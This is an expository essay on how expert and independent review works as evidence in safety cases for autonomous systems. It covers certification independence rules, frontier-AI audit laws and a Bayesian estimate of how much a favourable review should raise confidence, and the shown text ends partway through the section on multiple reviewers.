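# Peer and expert review as evidence in safety arguments for new autonomous technologies

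## Assurance arguments and the places where expert review enters them

Before a nuclear plant, an aircraft or a driverless vehicle goes into service, its developer usually has to persuade somebody else that it is safe enough. One common way is to write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. Engineers call an assurance case for safety a safety case. In peer and expert review, people who know the field examine the argument or the work behind it. Developers and regulators treat the results as evidence, alongside tests and mathematical proofs, but engineers disagree about how much weight to give reviews. The disagreement matters most for new autonomous technologies, because there is less evidence of other kinds.

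Assurance cases are much older than driverless vehicles. Smith, Sayari Nejad and Wassyng (2019), in *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases*, trace them to a series of serious accidents that began with the one at the Windscale nuclear site in Britain in the late 1950s. Until then, regulators and developers had interacted too little, although developers often knew more about the safety of their products than regulators did. In an assurance case, the developer explains to the regulator why the product is safe, and the regulator judges that explanation.

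*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) identifies the explicit argument as the main novelty of assurance cases. A traditional standard essentially specifies which evidence to produce. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit rationale for them. An assurance case must include the rationale, so reviewers can challenge it.

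### A driverless shuttle and its list of hazards

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital, and the local authority asks for a safety case. The company's main claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route. (A claim is a statement that its author asserts as true and needs to support.) The company supports its main claim with two others, that it has listed every hazard on the route and that it has brought each listed hazard under control. The evidence for these two claims might include the minutes of a hazard workshop, simulator runs and brake tests.

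The argument depends heavily on the list of hazards being complete. If the people at the workshop forgot about ambulances reversing out of the hospital bay, passengers remain exposed to that hazard, however carefully the others are handled. Yet the claim that the list is complete is easy to overlook. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most widely used way of drawing these arguments. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) contains a small example in which a developer argues from the elimination of all hazards. In that example, "All credible hazards have been identified" appears as an assumption, which in GSN means a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

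Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, treat the identification of hazardous scenarios as a claim that needs its own argument. They describe a hazardous scenario by what the vehicle is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. In one example, a driverless car approaches a roundabout and enters it while a cyclist is on the roundabout to the car's right. They also compare the real state of the road with what the vehicle's software registers. For example, a car that stops for a cyclist who is not there may be hit from behind. A developer who works through every decision point this way can argue that the analysis covered the relevant decisions and the vehicle's interactions with its surroundings. The developer must then validate the resulting list of scenarios, which is one point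 where experts are involved.

### Review as evidence inside the case

Hawkins and colleagues give more than one way to validate the list of scenarios. A suitably qualified and experienced person can independently review the scenarios and their rationale, or the developer can do further analysis, such as simulating operating scenarios to look for situations that the first analysis missed. Either way, the results go into a validation report, which the developer cites to support the claim that the list is complete, so an expert's opinion has the same place in the argument as a simulation result.

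For the shuttle, three road-safety engineers might read the list of hazards, walk the route and sign a statement that they know of no missing hazard. Strictly, they are reporting only on their own knowledge. The company still has to infer that the list is complete, and the strength of that inference depends on who the engineers were and how hard they looked.

Smith and colleagues documented this use of review for 3dfim+, a medical-imaging program of about 1,700 lines that computes how closely the measured signal at each point of a brain scan follows an ideal signal defined by the user. The team, which had not written the program, built an assurance case for the claim that 3dfim+ delivers correct outputs when used for its intended purpose. To do so, it wrote a new requirements document for the program. The case cites a domain expert's approval as evidence that this document has the qualities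 it should, such as completeness. It also includes acceptance criteria for the reviewer's résumé, because the team wanted to guard against bias and believed that "qualified" should be defined before looking for a reviewer.

The reviewer had an engineering degree and over ten years' experience in medical imaging. He answered a set of questions on each section of the document, including whether he could calculate the correlation coefficient from the information provided and whether the definition of the program's ranking function was clear. Most of his answers led to no changes, but the team clarified some symbols, such as the one for the natural numbers.

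The team found the more serious gaps while building the case. The original documentation only partly described the coordinate system and did not specify how the program ranks tied values. The program also did not warn users that they must check themselves whether their data suit its statistical model.

The review found almost no faults, but it is hard to know how much weight to give that result. The document may have been good, or the single reviewer, who was answering questions about clarity, may have missed faults. The team had no separate count of remaining faults to compare with his findings. Smith and colleagues expect that in a live project they could ask more of reviewers, who would have a greater vested interest in its success. That is plausible, but rules on independence are meant to exclude reviewers with a stake in the outcome.

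### Review as a test of the argument

An expert who reviews the shuttle's whole case instead examines the argument itself for places where it fails. Tim Kelly, one of the developers of GSN, published a procedure for this in 2007, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group reproduces it in the standard. It has four steps, in increasing order of difficulty, followed by an audit of the evidence. A reviewer who cannot complete one step may have little reason to start the next, because unclear presentation alone can make an argument look weak.

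To understand the argument, the reviewer first identifies its main claims, assumptions, context, evidence and strategies, which are the explanations of how lower claims support a higher one. Regular reviewers report this as a key difficulty. Too often they have to extract the argument from the documents, which Kelly calls "industrial archaeology", and then spend whole rounds of comments on presentation. In the shuttle's case, she might discover at this point that the company never states the completeness claim.

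She next checks whether the argument is well-formed in structure, looking for claims without support, evidence without a clear role and circular reasoning. If the company argues that its list is complete because a thousand simulated trips produced no hazard outside it, but its engineers generated the trips from that list, the argument is circular. Software can catch some structural faults, but probably not this one, because finding it requires somebody to ask where the trips came from.

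At the third step, expressive sufficiency, the reviewer asks whether the author has said enough for a reader to understand the argument fully. For example, a claim about "all hazards on the route" leaves open whether the route includes the hospital car park and whether the claim covers snow or darkness. The reviewer can demand those details before continuing.

Kelly's fourth step is criticism and defeat. Assurance arguments are generally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough, and Kelly lists six attributes that this can depend on. The shuttle examples below are invented.

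| Attribute | What the reviewer asks | A failing in the shuttle's case |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the support extend to the whole conclusion? | The workshop considered only daytime running. |
| Dependency | Are separate strands of support truly independent? | The workshop and the simulator both relied on one out-of-date map. |
| Definition | Is the claim too narrow or too loose? | The claim holds only for dry weekdays. |
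| Directness | Does the support address the conclusion itself? | The company shows only that staff followed a recognised procedure. |
| Relevance | Does the evidence concern this system? | The simulator ran an earlier version of the driving software. |
| Robustness | Would a small change in the evidence upset the claim? | The claim survives only if two near misses in the trials count as harmless. |

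Kelly advises reviewers to name the attribute at fault, because an author can do more with "lack of coverage" than with "insufficient argument".

In the audit, the reviewer checks that the evidence exists and that it supports the claims as written. If the company claims to have closed every entry in its hazard log, she checks the entries. She also considers how far to trust each item of evidence, based on how many mistakes it contains, how competent the people who produced it were, and whether suitable people reviewed it. The three engineers' signed statement about the hazard list is one of the items she has to audit.

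Along the way she produces defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning in an assurance case. She finds one at the second step, in the circular argument above. Most arise in the fourth step and the audit. The hardest to find depend on facts that the company left out, because the reviewer must know the field well enough to notice what is missing.

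Kelly distinguishes two ways in which such knowledge can challenge a case. In a rebuttal, the reviewer has evidence for the opposite conclusion. For example, another operator's incident report might describe a hazard on a similar route that is missing from the company's list. In undercutting, the reviewer disputes the inference but not the premises. Kelly's example is a driver travelling at 80 mph. One might conclude that he is breaking the speed limit until one learns that he is on a private road. For the shuttle, a reviewer might point out that the three engineers walked the route during the school holidays. They did agree that the list was complete, but their agreement is then weak evidence that it covers the hazards at the crossing outside the school.

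Reviewers can always, in theory, undercut an inductive step, so Kelly asks them to use judgement rather than seek a certainty that no such argument can reach. They probably err more often in the other direction, by accepting an argument too readily. Rushby names confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, as the main human weakness to counter when evaluating assurance cases. One remedy is to make doubt a routine part of the work, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes generic defeaters for reviewing and strengthening arguments. A counter-case combines a reviewer's defeaters into a structured argument that the case does not justify its conclusion.

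### Review as a ground for trust

Neither the shuttle's passengers nor the hospital's managers will ever go through these steps. According to earlier research cited in *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Many developers also keep their cases private for commercial reasons, so outsiders have to rely on the report that competent reviewers examined the case. A regulator can be partly in the same position if its staff lack deep expertise in the particular problem.

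For such readers, the words "experts have reviewed it" carry little information. Smith and colleagues similarly complain that nobody seems to state explicitly what qualifies the reviewers of scientific software, including the code for a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, which documents or code they read, and which concerns they check. These details matter to the hospital's managers because approval of a hazard list covers much less than approval of a shuttle. The managers should also ask whether one opinion is being counted twice, which is another instance of Kelly's problem of dependency. If the engineers who confirmed the list later vouch for the whole case, their second statement adds less than an independent reviewer's would.

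Automated tools might eventually let more people examine an assurance case for themselves. Yu and colleagues had four language models review assurance cases and found that the models were useful assistants but still needed human reviewers, because some of their comments were false and others were too generic to help. Newer models have since replaced all four and may do better.

### Kinds of review, and formal evidence

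"Expert review" covers several activities, which differ in what the reviewers examine. In peer review, people with similar expertise to the authors, sometimes from the same organisation, usually examine a piece of technical work, checking for example whether the analyst treated a roundabout correctly. Kelly thinks highly of review inside the developer's own organisation because the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince. However, the reviewer needs to have kept some distance from the case or be able to imagine being responsible for accepting it.

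In an independent review, the reviewers did not produce the work and do not answer to those who did. They may check the same analysis, but often they judge the whole case and whether its conclusion should be accepted. Certification rules define degrees of independence. An expert panel examines a question that the records alone cannot settle, such as whether any hazard is missing, and gives a pooled judgement, which may or may not be independent. A compliance audit compares records with the requirements of a standard. The auditor can establish that the company held its hazard workshop, that the right people attended and that they signed the minutes, without forming a view on whether the list of hazards is complete.

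Unlike these opinions, formal evidence comes from a fixed procedure that others can repeat. The procedure may be mathematical proof, statistical testing, or exhaustive model checking, in which a program explores every state of a system model to see whether a stated property can fail. Like expert opinion, formal evidence can support a claim in an assurance case. In a small example by Yuan and Kelly, a formal analysis and extensive testing support the claim "Hazard H1 cannot occur". The analysis shows that a condition relating to the hazard cannot occur, and the hazard did not occur during testing. Someone still has to judge whether the condition in the analysis represents the real hazard.

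For the shuttle, a model checker could establish that in every state of the door controller's model the doors stay shut while the wheels turn. No comparable procedure could establish that the hazard list is complete. It would need a full description of everything that can happen on the route, and any doubt about the completeness of the list would apply equally to the description. RAIN, a British research programme on robots for the nuclear industry, calls for the strongest possible verification of autonomous components, with formal methods "where they are applicable". They are mostly not applicable to the completeness of a hazard list.

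### Why new technology leans on experts

A company running an ordinary bus can point to established standards and decades of service. Rushby describes how early assurance methods grew out of such experience, as investigators studied accidents and industries adopted practices to prevent a repeat. The service record also provides some check on the standards. As of 2015, he reports, nobody had traced a serious airplane incident to faulty software, although some had come from faulty requirements for systems implemented in software. Standards and service records are weaker evidence for a new kind of system, because the records concern different machines and the standards may not anticipate the new hazards. *Annexe 5*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, similarly contrasts general standards that invite box-ticking with arguments that a developer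 builds for one AI application in a particular setting.

Developers of autonomous systems have some guidance to follow. Hawkins complained of "very little guidance or set standards" in Silicon Republic's *How scientists are trying to make autonomous tech safer*, but he and his colleagues have since published guidance of their own. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. The shuttle's brakes and doors are therefore fairly ordinary engineering. For what the vehicle perceives and decides, the company can find guidance on how to construct a safety argument but has little operating history to use as evidence. Someone has to judge whether the workshop considered enough situations, and the company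 will ask experts, although they have also seen few such shuttles in service.

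## What certification rules require of reviewers

If the shuttle company follows an established safety standard, it cannot simply pick experts it likes, because standards commonly specify how independent a reviewer must be from the people who did the work. Some also distinguish claims that a reviewer's opinion can support from those that need tests or analysis. These rules show how much weight institutions are willing to give review, but they do not show that review works. A committee can require an independent assessor because its members believe from experience that assessors catch mistakes, even if no one has measured how many they catch.

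### Independence rises with the severity of failure

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and several industries have adapted it. Engineers who apply it give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A function that works continuously must average fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at SIL 1, and fewer than one in 100 million hours at SIL 4. The standard then sets a minimum level of independence for whoever carries out the functional safety assessment, which examines whether the system is as safe as required.

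At SIL 1, the standard requires only an independent person as assessor. SIL 2 calls for an independent person or department, SIL 3 for an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 for an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the stricter option applies when the developer lacks experience with similar designs, the design is unusually complex, or the technology is new. A driverless shuttle meets most of these conditions, so a SIL 3 function on it would probably need an assessor from an independent organisation. A SIL 3 function on a familiar machine might need only an assessor from an independent department.

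ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It assigns hazards an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation and how easily people could avoid the harm. It also defines four degrees of independence for reviews.

| Level | Is the review compulsory? | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | No, only recommended | Someone other than the author |
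| I1 | Yes | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Yes | Someone outside the author's team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Yes | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

Suppose the shuttle's engineers rate a failure of the brake lights as ASIL B and a sudden loss of steering as ASIL D. For the brake lights, ISO 26262 recommends a functional safety assessment at I0. The company may skip it or give it to anyone who did not design the lights, including a colleague on the same team. For the steering, the assessment is compulsory at I3, and the assessor cannot report to the steering department's managers, depend on its budget or answer to whoever releases its product.

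The exception is the review of the hazard analysis, for which ISO 26262 requires I3 whatever the ASIL, presumably because the ASILs come out of that analysis. If the engineers underrate a hazard, every later review of that hazard will be weaker. The standard covers only malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, so it does not apply when a shuttle's parts all work but its software misjudges a cyclist.

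In aviation, DO-178C specifies which objectives developers must satisfy with independence. For verification, independence means that someone other than the item's author checks it, although a tool can sometimes replace that person. The most critical software has 71 objectives, 30 of which require independence. At the lowest level that has any objectives, 2 of 26 require it.

Even at the strictest of these levels, the reviewer may work for the company under review. IEC 61508 allows a large firm to supply its own "independent organisation" if that part of the firm has separate management and resources. The assessor still has the same employer and shares a commercial interest with the people whose work she checks. The US regulator similarly delegated parts of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees.

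### Whether review can replace proof or testing

IEC 61508 lists software techniques and how strongly it recommends each one at each SIL. At SIL 4, it rates formal methods, which describe and check software mathematically, as "highly recommended". A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique should record the reasons and agree them with the assessor. Whether a developer has to produce a mathematical proof can therefore depend on the assessor's opinion.

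DO-178C distinguishes analysis, which provides repeatable evidence of correctness, from review, which provides a qualitative assessment. Developers can use either to support objectives about requirements, design and source code. But to show that the finished program meets its requirements, they must run it, and reviewing the code is not a substitute. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and some tests with formal analysis.

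British defence rules leave more to judgement. The 2007 issue of Defence Standard 00-56 required contractors to provide objective, analytical evidence where possible, which implies that they could offer expert opinion where it was not. Assessors have traditionally judged software by whether its developer followed a set life-cycle process. In *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, a doctoral thesis with defence sponsorship, Standish argues that accepting only this kind of evidence may exclude sound technical solutions. He built a tool for combining diverse kinds of evidence, tried it on defence case studies, and concluded that a diverse set could reach a level of compliance equivalent to a full process-based approach. But the tool relies on people's judgements about the characteristics of each item of evidence, so the equivalence partly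 depends on expert opinion.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear safety regulator, expects two demonstrations when a safety system depends heavily on software. The first, "production excellence", shows that the developer applied good technical practice and quality management, and tested the software comprehensively. The second is independent confidence-building. A team independent of the supplier checks the final software, preferably by methods that differ from the supplier's, and assesses the supplier's testing programme. ONR expects measures to compensate for any weakness in the production process.

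The independent team in a nuclear project reads documents and gives an opinion, but it may also produce formal evidence by running its own analysis of the code or its own statistical tests. ONR wants both independence and formality for its most important software. The two are separate, so a rule that requires only an independent reviewer may not lead to any proof or new tests.

### How an assessor plans the work

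Rules on independence do not cover how to carry out an assessment. In Britain, an independent safety assessor (ISA) can consult the ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), which has the support of four professional bodies but no legal force. It applies to any document presented as an argument that a system is safe, whatever its format. Assessors who do not need to be independent can also use it by leaving out the parts on independence.

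The person who draws up the plan must first understand the system, its surroundings and what could go wrong. She must then show that the assessor is competent in each of these and in the kinds of argument and evidence such a safety case normally uses. For the shuttle, this would include machine learning, the hospital's traffic and the local authority's tolerance of risk. Few people know all of that, so the plan must explain how specialists will fill the gaps, including any that might open later if somebody retires.

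The next decision is how rigorous the assessment should be, which the working group relates to judgements of how likely the safety case is to contain errors that matter and how much harm the system could do at worst. Assessors should not base the rigour on the risk that the safety case itself claims. Suppose the shuttle company calculates a very small risk but makes a serious mistake in the calculation. An assessor who checked it only lightly because the figure was small would probably miss the mistake.

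Novel technology makes errors in the safety case more likely because the developers may not fully understand it, and complexity does so because they may leave something out. A weak safety management system or a history of weak safety cases should also make the assessor more cautious. Developers with little experience are more likely to make mistakes through unfamiliarity, and those with a great deal of it through complacency. This warning about experience is sensible, but it doesn't help an assessor decide which of two teams to trust more.

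How rigorously the assessor examines a safety case depends on coverage, which is how many strands of the argument she follows, and depth, which is how far down each strand she goes. She can vary both within one case, for example by tracing every claim about the shuttle's response to pedestrians down to individual test results while sampling the claims about minor injuries from the folding seats. Full coverage is typically appropriate for novel systems. If the safety case lacks the depth she planned to examine, she should treat that as a weakness of the case, not as a reason to stop early.

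The ISA Working Group lists lighter and more rigorous techniques for each kind of material. Some of these techniques appear below.

| Material | Lighter check | More rigorous check |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Are they credible? | Structured reading by several reviewers |
| Calculations | Are the results plausible? | Repeat them, use a different method, vary the inputs |
| Evidence | Is it plausible? | Compare it with independent data for the specific environment |
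| Tests | Are the results plausible? | Assess applicability, coverage, method, conduct and results |
| List of hazards | Informal assessment | Structured analysis of completeness and correctness |

Two assessors with the same qualifications could therefore both report that they had reviewed the shuttle's hazard list, even if one had looked it over informally and the other had done a structured analysis. But the working group expects assessors to justify their own conclusions with argument and evidence, so a full ISA report should show which kind of check the assessor made.

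The plan must also protect the assessment from the client's timetable. The client may comment on draft reports but may not veto them or require changes, and the plan should provide a way to take exceptional concerns to someone more senior than the assessor's usual contacts. The assessor judges the final version of the safety case, though what she learned from earlier drafts can inform that judgement. She must also minimise delay to the project. The working group acknowledges that negative findings may arrive when there is very little time to change the system or the case. It recommends raising concerns early, agreeing firm dates for documents and putting safety first. Those measures should help, but an assessor who finds a serious fault a week before launch will still be under pressure.

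The guidance also states that greater rigour makes detecting an error more likely. This is plausible, but the working group gives no detection rates, so a client cannot use the guidance to work out how much extra assurance a more expensive assessment provides.

### Drones

Drone rules are unusually explicit about the progression from the developer's word to outside review. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, publishes a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), which European regulators let operators use when applying for permission to fly riskier missions. The operator assesses the risks to people on the ground and in the air, then uses them to determine a level from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator must meet safety objectives with greater robustness.

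Robustness combines integrity, the amount of safety a measure provides, with assurance, how well the operator has shown that the measure provides it. Assurance has three levels. At the low level, the operator only declares that the measure has the necessary integrity. At the medium level, the operator supplies supporting evidence, typically test results for equipment or proof of experience for people. At the high level, a competent third party has found the integrity acceptable.

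The overall robustness is the lower of the two ratings. A drone's parachute might have high integrity, but if the only support for this is the operator's own declaration, the parachute counts as a measure of low robustness. Third-party validation changes how much credit the operator gets for the parachute, even though the parachute itself stays the same, so validation has a fixed value in the authority's decision. JARUS ranks validation above the operator's own test evidence, which is reasonable if the third party examines that evidence and adds to it. The extra credit is harder to justify if the third party only confirms that the documents are in order.

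### Driverless vehicles

Developers of driverless vehicles can follow UL 4600, a voluntary standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, first published in 2020. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, write that safety cases have since become a best practice for such vehicles. UL 4600 lists topics that engineers should have considered. It also requires the developer to audit its own work and to obtain an independent assessment.

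Wagner and Carlan work for a consultancy that helped write UL 4600 and advises developers on it, so they have an interest in its success. But they point out that a vehicle's software and surroundings keep changing, and that a safety case that no longer matches the vehicle gives false assurance. They propose linking claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements such as the rate of near misses or perception failures, so that a bad reading would show that a claim may be false. If the problem is serious, the developer might ground the fleet while it investigates. Reviews can go out of date too, because any assessor's verdict concerns one version of the case, which may no longer match the vehicle after a major software update.

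European law goes further by giving reviewers power over market access. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer that wants type approval for a fully automated vehicle must submit its safety concept to a national approval authority or to a technical service the authority has designated, often a private testing company. The reviewers assess the safety concept, audit the manufacturer's safety management system and check the credibility of any simulations. The vehicle must also pass physical tests, and a good result in either the review or the tests does not excuse a failure in the other.

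UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems and has been in force since 2021, similarly combines an audit with tests. Auditors must be competent to assess work against ISO 26262 and a related standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, and they should be able to show this competence through qualifications or training records. Both regulations bind manufacturers that seek approval under them. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so UL 4600 is voluntary unless another rule or a contract requires it.

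### Frontier AI

Rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are much newer, and most of them concern the developer's procedures more than the safety of a particular model. Illinois has the strongest requirement in the United States, under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Act applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. From January 2028, such a developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

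The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Act also includes provisions to secure the auditor's independence and access to all necessary materials. The audit report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

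This is mainly a compliance audit. The Act requires each developer to write and follow a framework for identifying and responding to dangerous capabilities. The developer chooses the thresholds. If it chose lenient ones and kept to them, an auditor could probably report substantial compliance without concluding that the model was acceptably safe. The auditor might criticise the thresholds in the recommendations, but Levi and colleagues describe no duty to judge them.

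A bad report does not automatically stop a release either. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to have the audit done counts as a violation. *IL SB0315* (LegiScan, 2026) gives private individuals no right to sue. The fines are small for companies of this size, so the published findings may matter more to them.

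California took a different route with two laws that Governor Newsom approved on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) directs a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Such an organisation must be independent, in its operations and management, of the company it assesses. The company may pay it at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one, and the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

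SB 813 also comes closer than most of the other rules to stating what a review is worth as evidence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the developer underwent an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The court decides how much weight to give the audit.

An earlier version of the bill dealt more with safety itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June text, a new commission would have written "advanced safety standards", and its criteria would have included whether a system had reached a level of risk appropriate to its purpose. The enacted law has no such commission and defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. Controls are easier to check than safety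 itself, which is one practical reason to prefer them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know about an AI system.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors but does not require developers to use them. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 2029. From then on, unregistered people may not sell or carry out the audits that the law covers. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship could reasonably impair their objectivity. Auditors who violate the law can be removed from the registry. MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law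 and both California laws.

In the European Union, the AI Act binds providers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Providers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test their models. They can skip external evaluation if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The requirement therefore depends on there being enough qualified evaluators. Unlike the American audits, these evaluations examine the model directly, although the provider still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

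The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is not binding. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The external reviewer assesses whether the controls work as intended and reports to the committee, which should ensure that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The companies can therefore choose different reviewers who use different methods, which will make it hard for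 outsiders to compare the results.

The table sets these regimes side by side. For the standards with graded levels, it shows the strictest level.

| Regime | Who reviews | Independent of whom | What they examine | Effect of a negative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (SIL 4) | A separate organisation | Those responsible for the work | Whether the system has reached the necessary safety | The assessor recommends rejection or sets conditions |
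| ISO 26262 (ASIL D) | A person at level I3 | The department that did the work | Safety processes, documents and the safety achieved | The developer makes corrections and repeats the assessment |
| DO-178C (most critical software) | Another person or a tool | The author of the item | Requirements, design, code and tests | The objective remains unmet |
| UK nuclear software | An independent team | The supplier | The final software and the testing programme | The regulator can withhold permission |
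| SORA (high assurance) | A competent third party | The operator | The integrity of each safety measure | The measure earns less credit, and the authority may refuse permission |
| UL 4600 | An independent assessor | Those who built the safety case | The safety case and its evidence | The developer cannot claim to conform; no direct legal effect |
| EU 2022/1426 and UN 157 | An approval authority or technical service | The manufacturer | Safety concept, safety management and test results | No type approval |
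| Illinois SB 315 | An external auditor | The developer | Compliance with the Act and internal controls | A published list of deviations and possible penalties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A designated organisation or registered auditor | The company under audit | AI risks, or controls needed to comply with state law | No automatic effect on release |
| EU code of practice | An external evaluator | The provider | The model | The provider weighs the result in its own decision |
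| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | The company | Controls, monitoring and detection | The board committee should see to repairs |

In nuclear power, vehicle approval and the riskier drone operations, an authority outside the company can refuse permission after a bad review. No American rule for frontier AI gives an outside authority that power, and as of October 2026 no state has an audit requirement in effect. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill would require large developers to hire verification organisations licensed by the government, and that Virginia is studying a similar scheme.

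Some developers say they want stricter rules than these. In a June 2026 essay that the California committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that authorities should be able to block or reverse a release if a model fails high safety standards. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would also change what reviewers examine. An independent evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and publish a review of the report's analysis, including any disagreement with its main claims about risk. Such a review would be much closer to Kelly's review of an argument than to an audit of internal controls.

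## How much a favourable review should raise confidence

Certification rules specify who must review a safety case and what happens if it is rejected, but not how much a pass should raise confidence. One can work this out by treating the verdict as evidence, like a test result, and asking how likely the reviewer would have been to pass the argument if it were bad.

### One reviewer

Suppose the local authority is 80% confident that the shuttle company's safety argument is sound, meaning that its evidence and reasoning justify its conclusion. The authority hires an assessor who passes 90% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones. These figures are invented, and few clients would know the real ones, although experimenters have measured how often some kinds of reviewer miss faults.

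Out of 1,000 arguments like this one, 800 would be sound. The assessor would pass 720 of those and 80 of the 200 unsound ones. Since 720 of the 800 arguments she passes would be sound, a pass raises the authority's confidence from 80% to 90%. She would reject 80 sound arguments and 120 unsound ones, so a rejection lowers the authority's confidence from 80% to 40%.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in one step:

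odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. This assessor passes 90% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones, so the ratio for a pass is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. If the authority starts with 80% confidence, or odds of 4 to 1, a pass raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. The ratio for a rejection is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, which lowers the odds from 4 to 1 to 2 to 3, or 40%. A rejection therefore changes the authority's confidence much more than a pass does, because this assessor seldom rejects a sound argument but often passes an unsound one.

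The table compares her with other invented reviewers, starting from 80% confidence each time.

| Reviewer | Passes sound arguments | Passes unsound arguments | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 10% | 9 | 97% | 31% |
| The shuttle's assessor | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 90% | 40% |
| Hard to please | 50% | 10% | 5 | 95% | 69% |
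| Checks only the paperwork | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 82% | 67% |
| Passes everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% | Never rejects |

A pass from the stricter reviewer should raise confidence more than one from the shuttle's assessor, even though the stricter reviewer rejects half of all sound arguments. A company that wants a quick approval therefore has a reason to avoid the reviewer whose approval would be more useful to readers.

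The authority's final confidence also depends on its initial confidence. If the technology is so new that the authority starts at 50%, a pass from the shuttle's assessor raises that to only 69%. People who start with different levels of confidence can still agree on the likelihood ratio, because it depends only on the reviewer.

The calculation also assumes that the authority would have heard about a rejection. Suppose the company privately hires three assessors with the same error rates, working independently, and shows the authority one favourable report. A sound argument would get at least one favourable report 99.9% of the time, and an unsound one 78% of the time. If the authority knew about this arrangement, the report should raise its confidence only to 84%.

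All these percentages concern the argument, and an unsound argument can still be about a safe shuttle. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use a formula that connects the two:

overall risk = p × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − p) × (risk without the argument)

Suppose the company argues that the risk of a serious injury is one in 10 million per trip, and that without its argument the authority would guess one in 10,000. If the authority is 80% confident that the argument is correct, its estimate of the overall risk is about one in 50,000. After one favourable review, the estimate halves to about one in 100,000, which is still about a hundred times the company's figure. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so refining the company's calculation further would make almost no difference.

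### More reviewers, and reviewers who share mistakes

If a second assessor has the same error rates and makes her mistakes independently, she will pass 648 of the 720 sound arguments that the first assessor passed and 32 of the 80 unsound ones. Confidence that an argument is sound after two passes is therefore 648/680, or about 95%. Seven passes would raise it above 99.9%, but only if all seven assessors had these error rates and made their mistakes independently.

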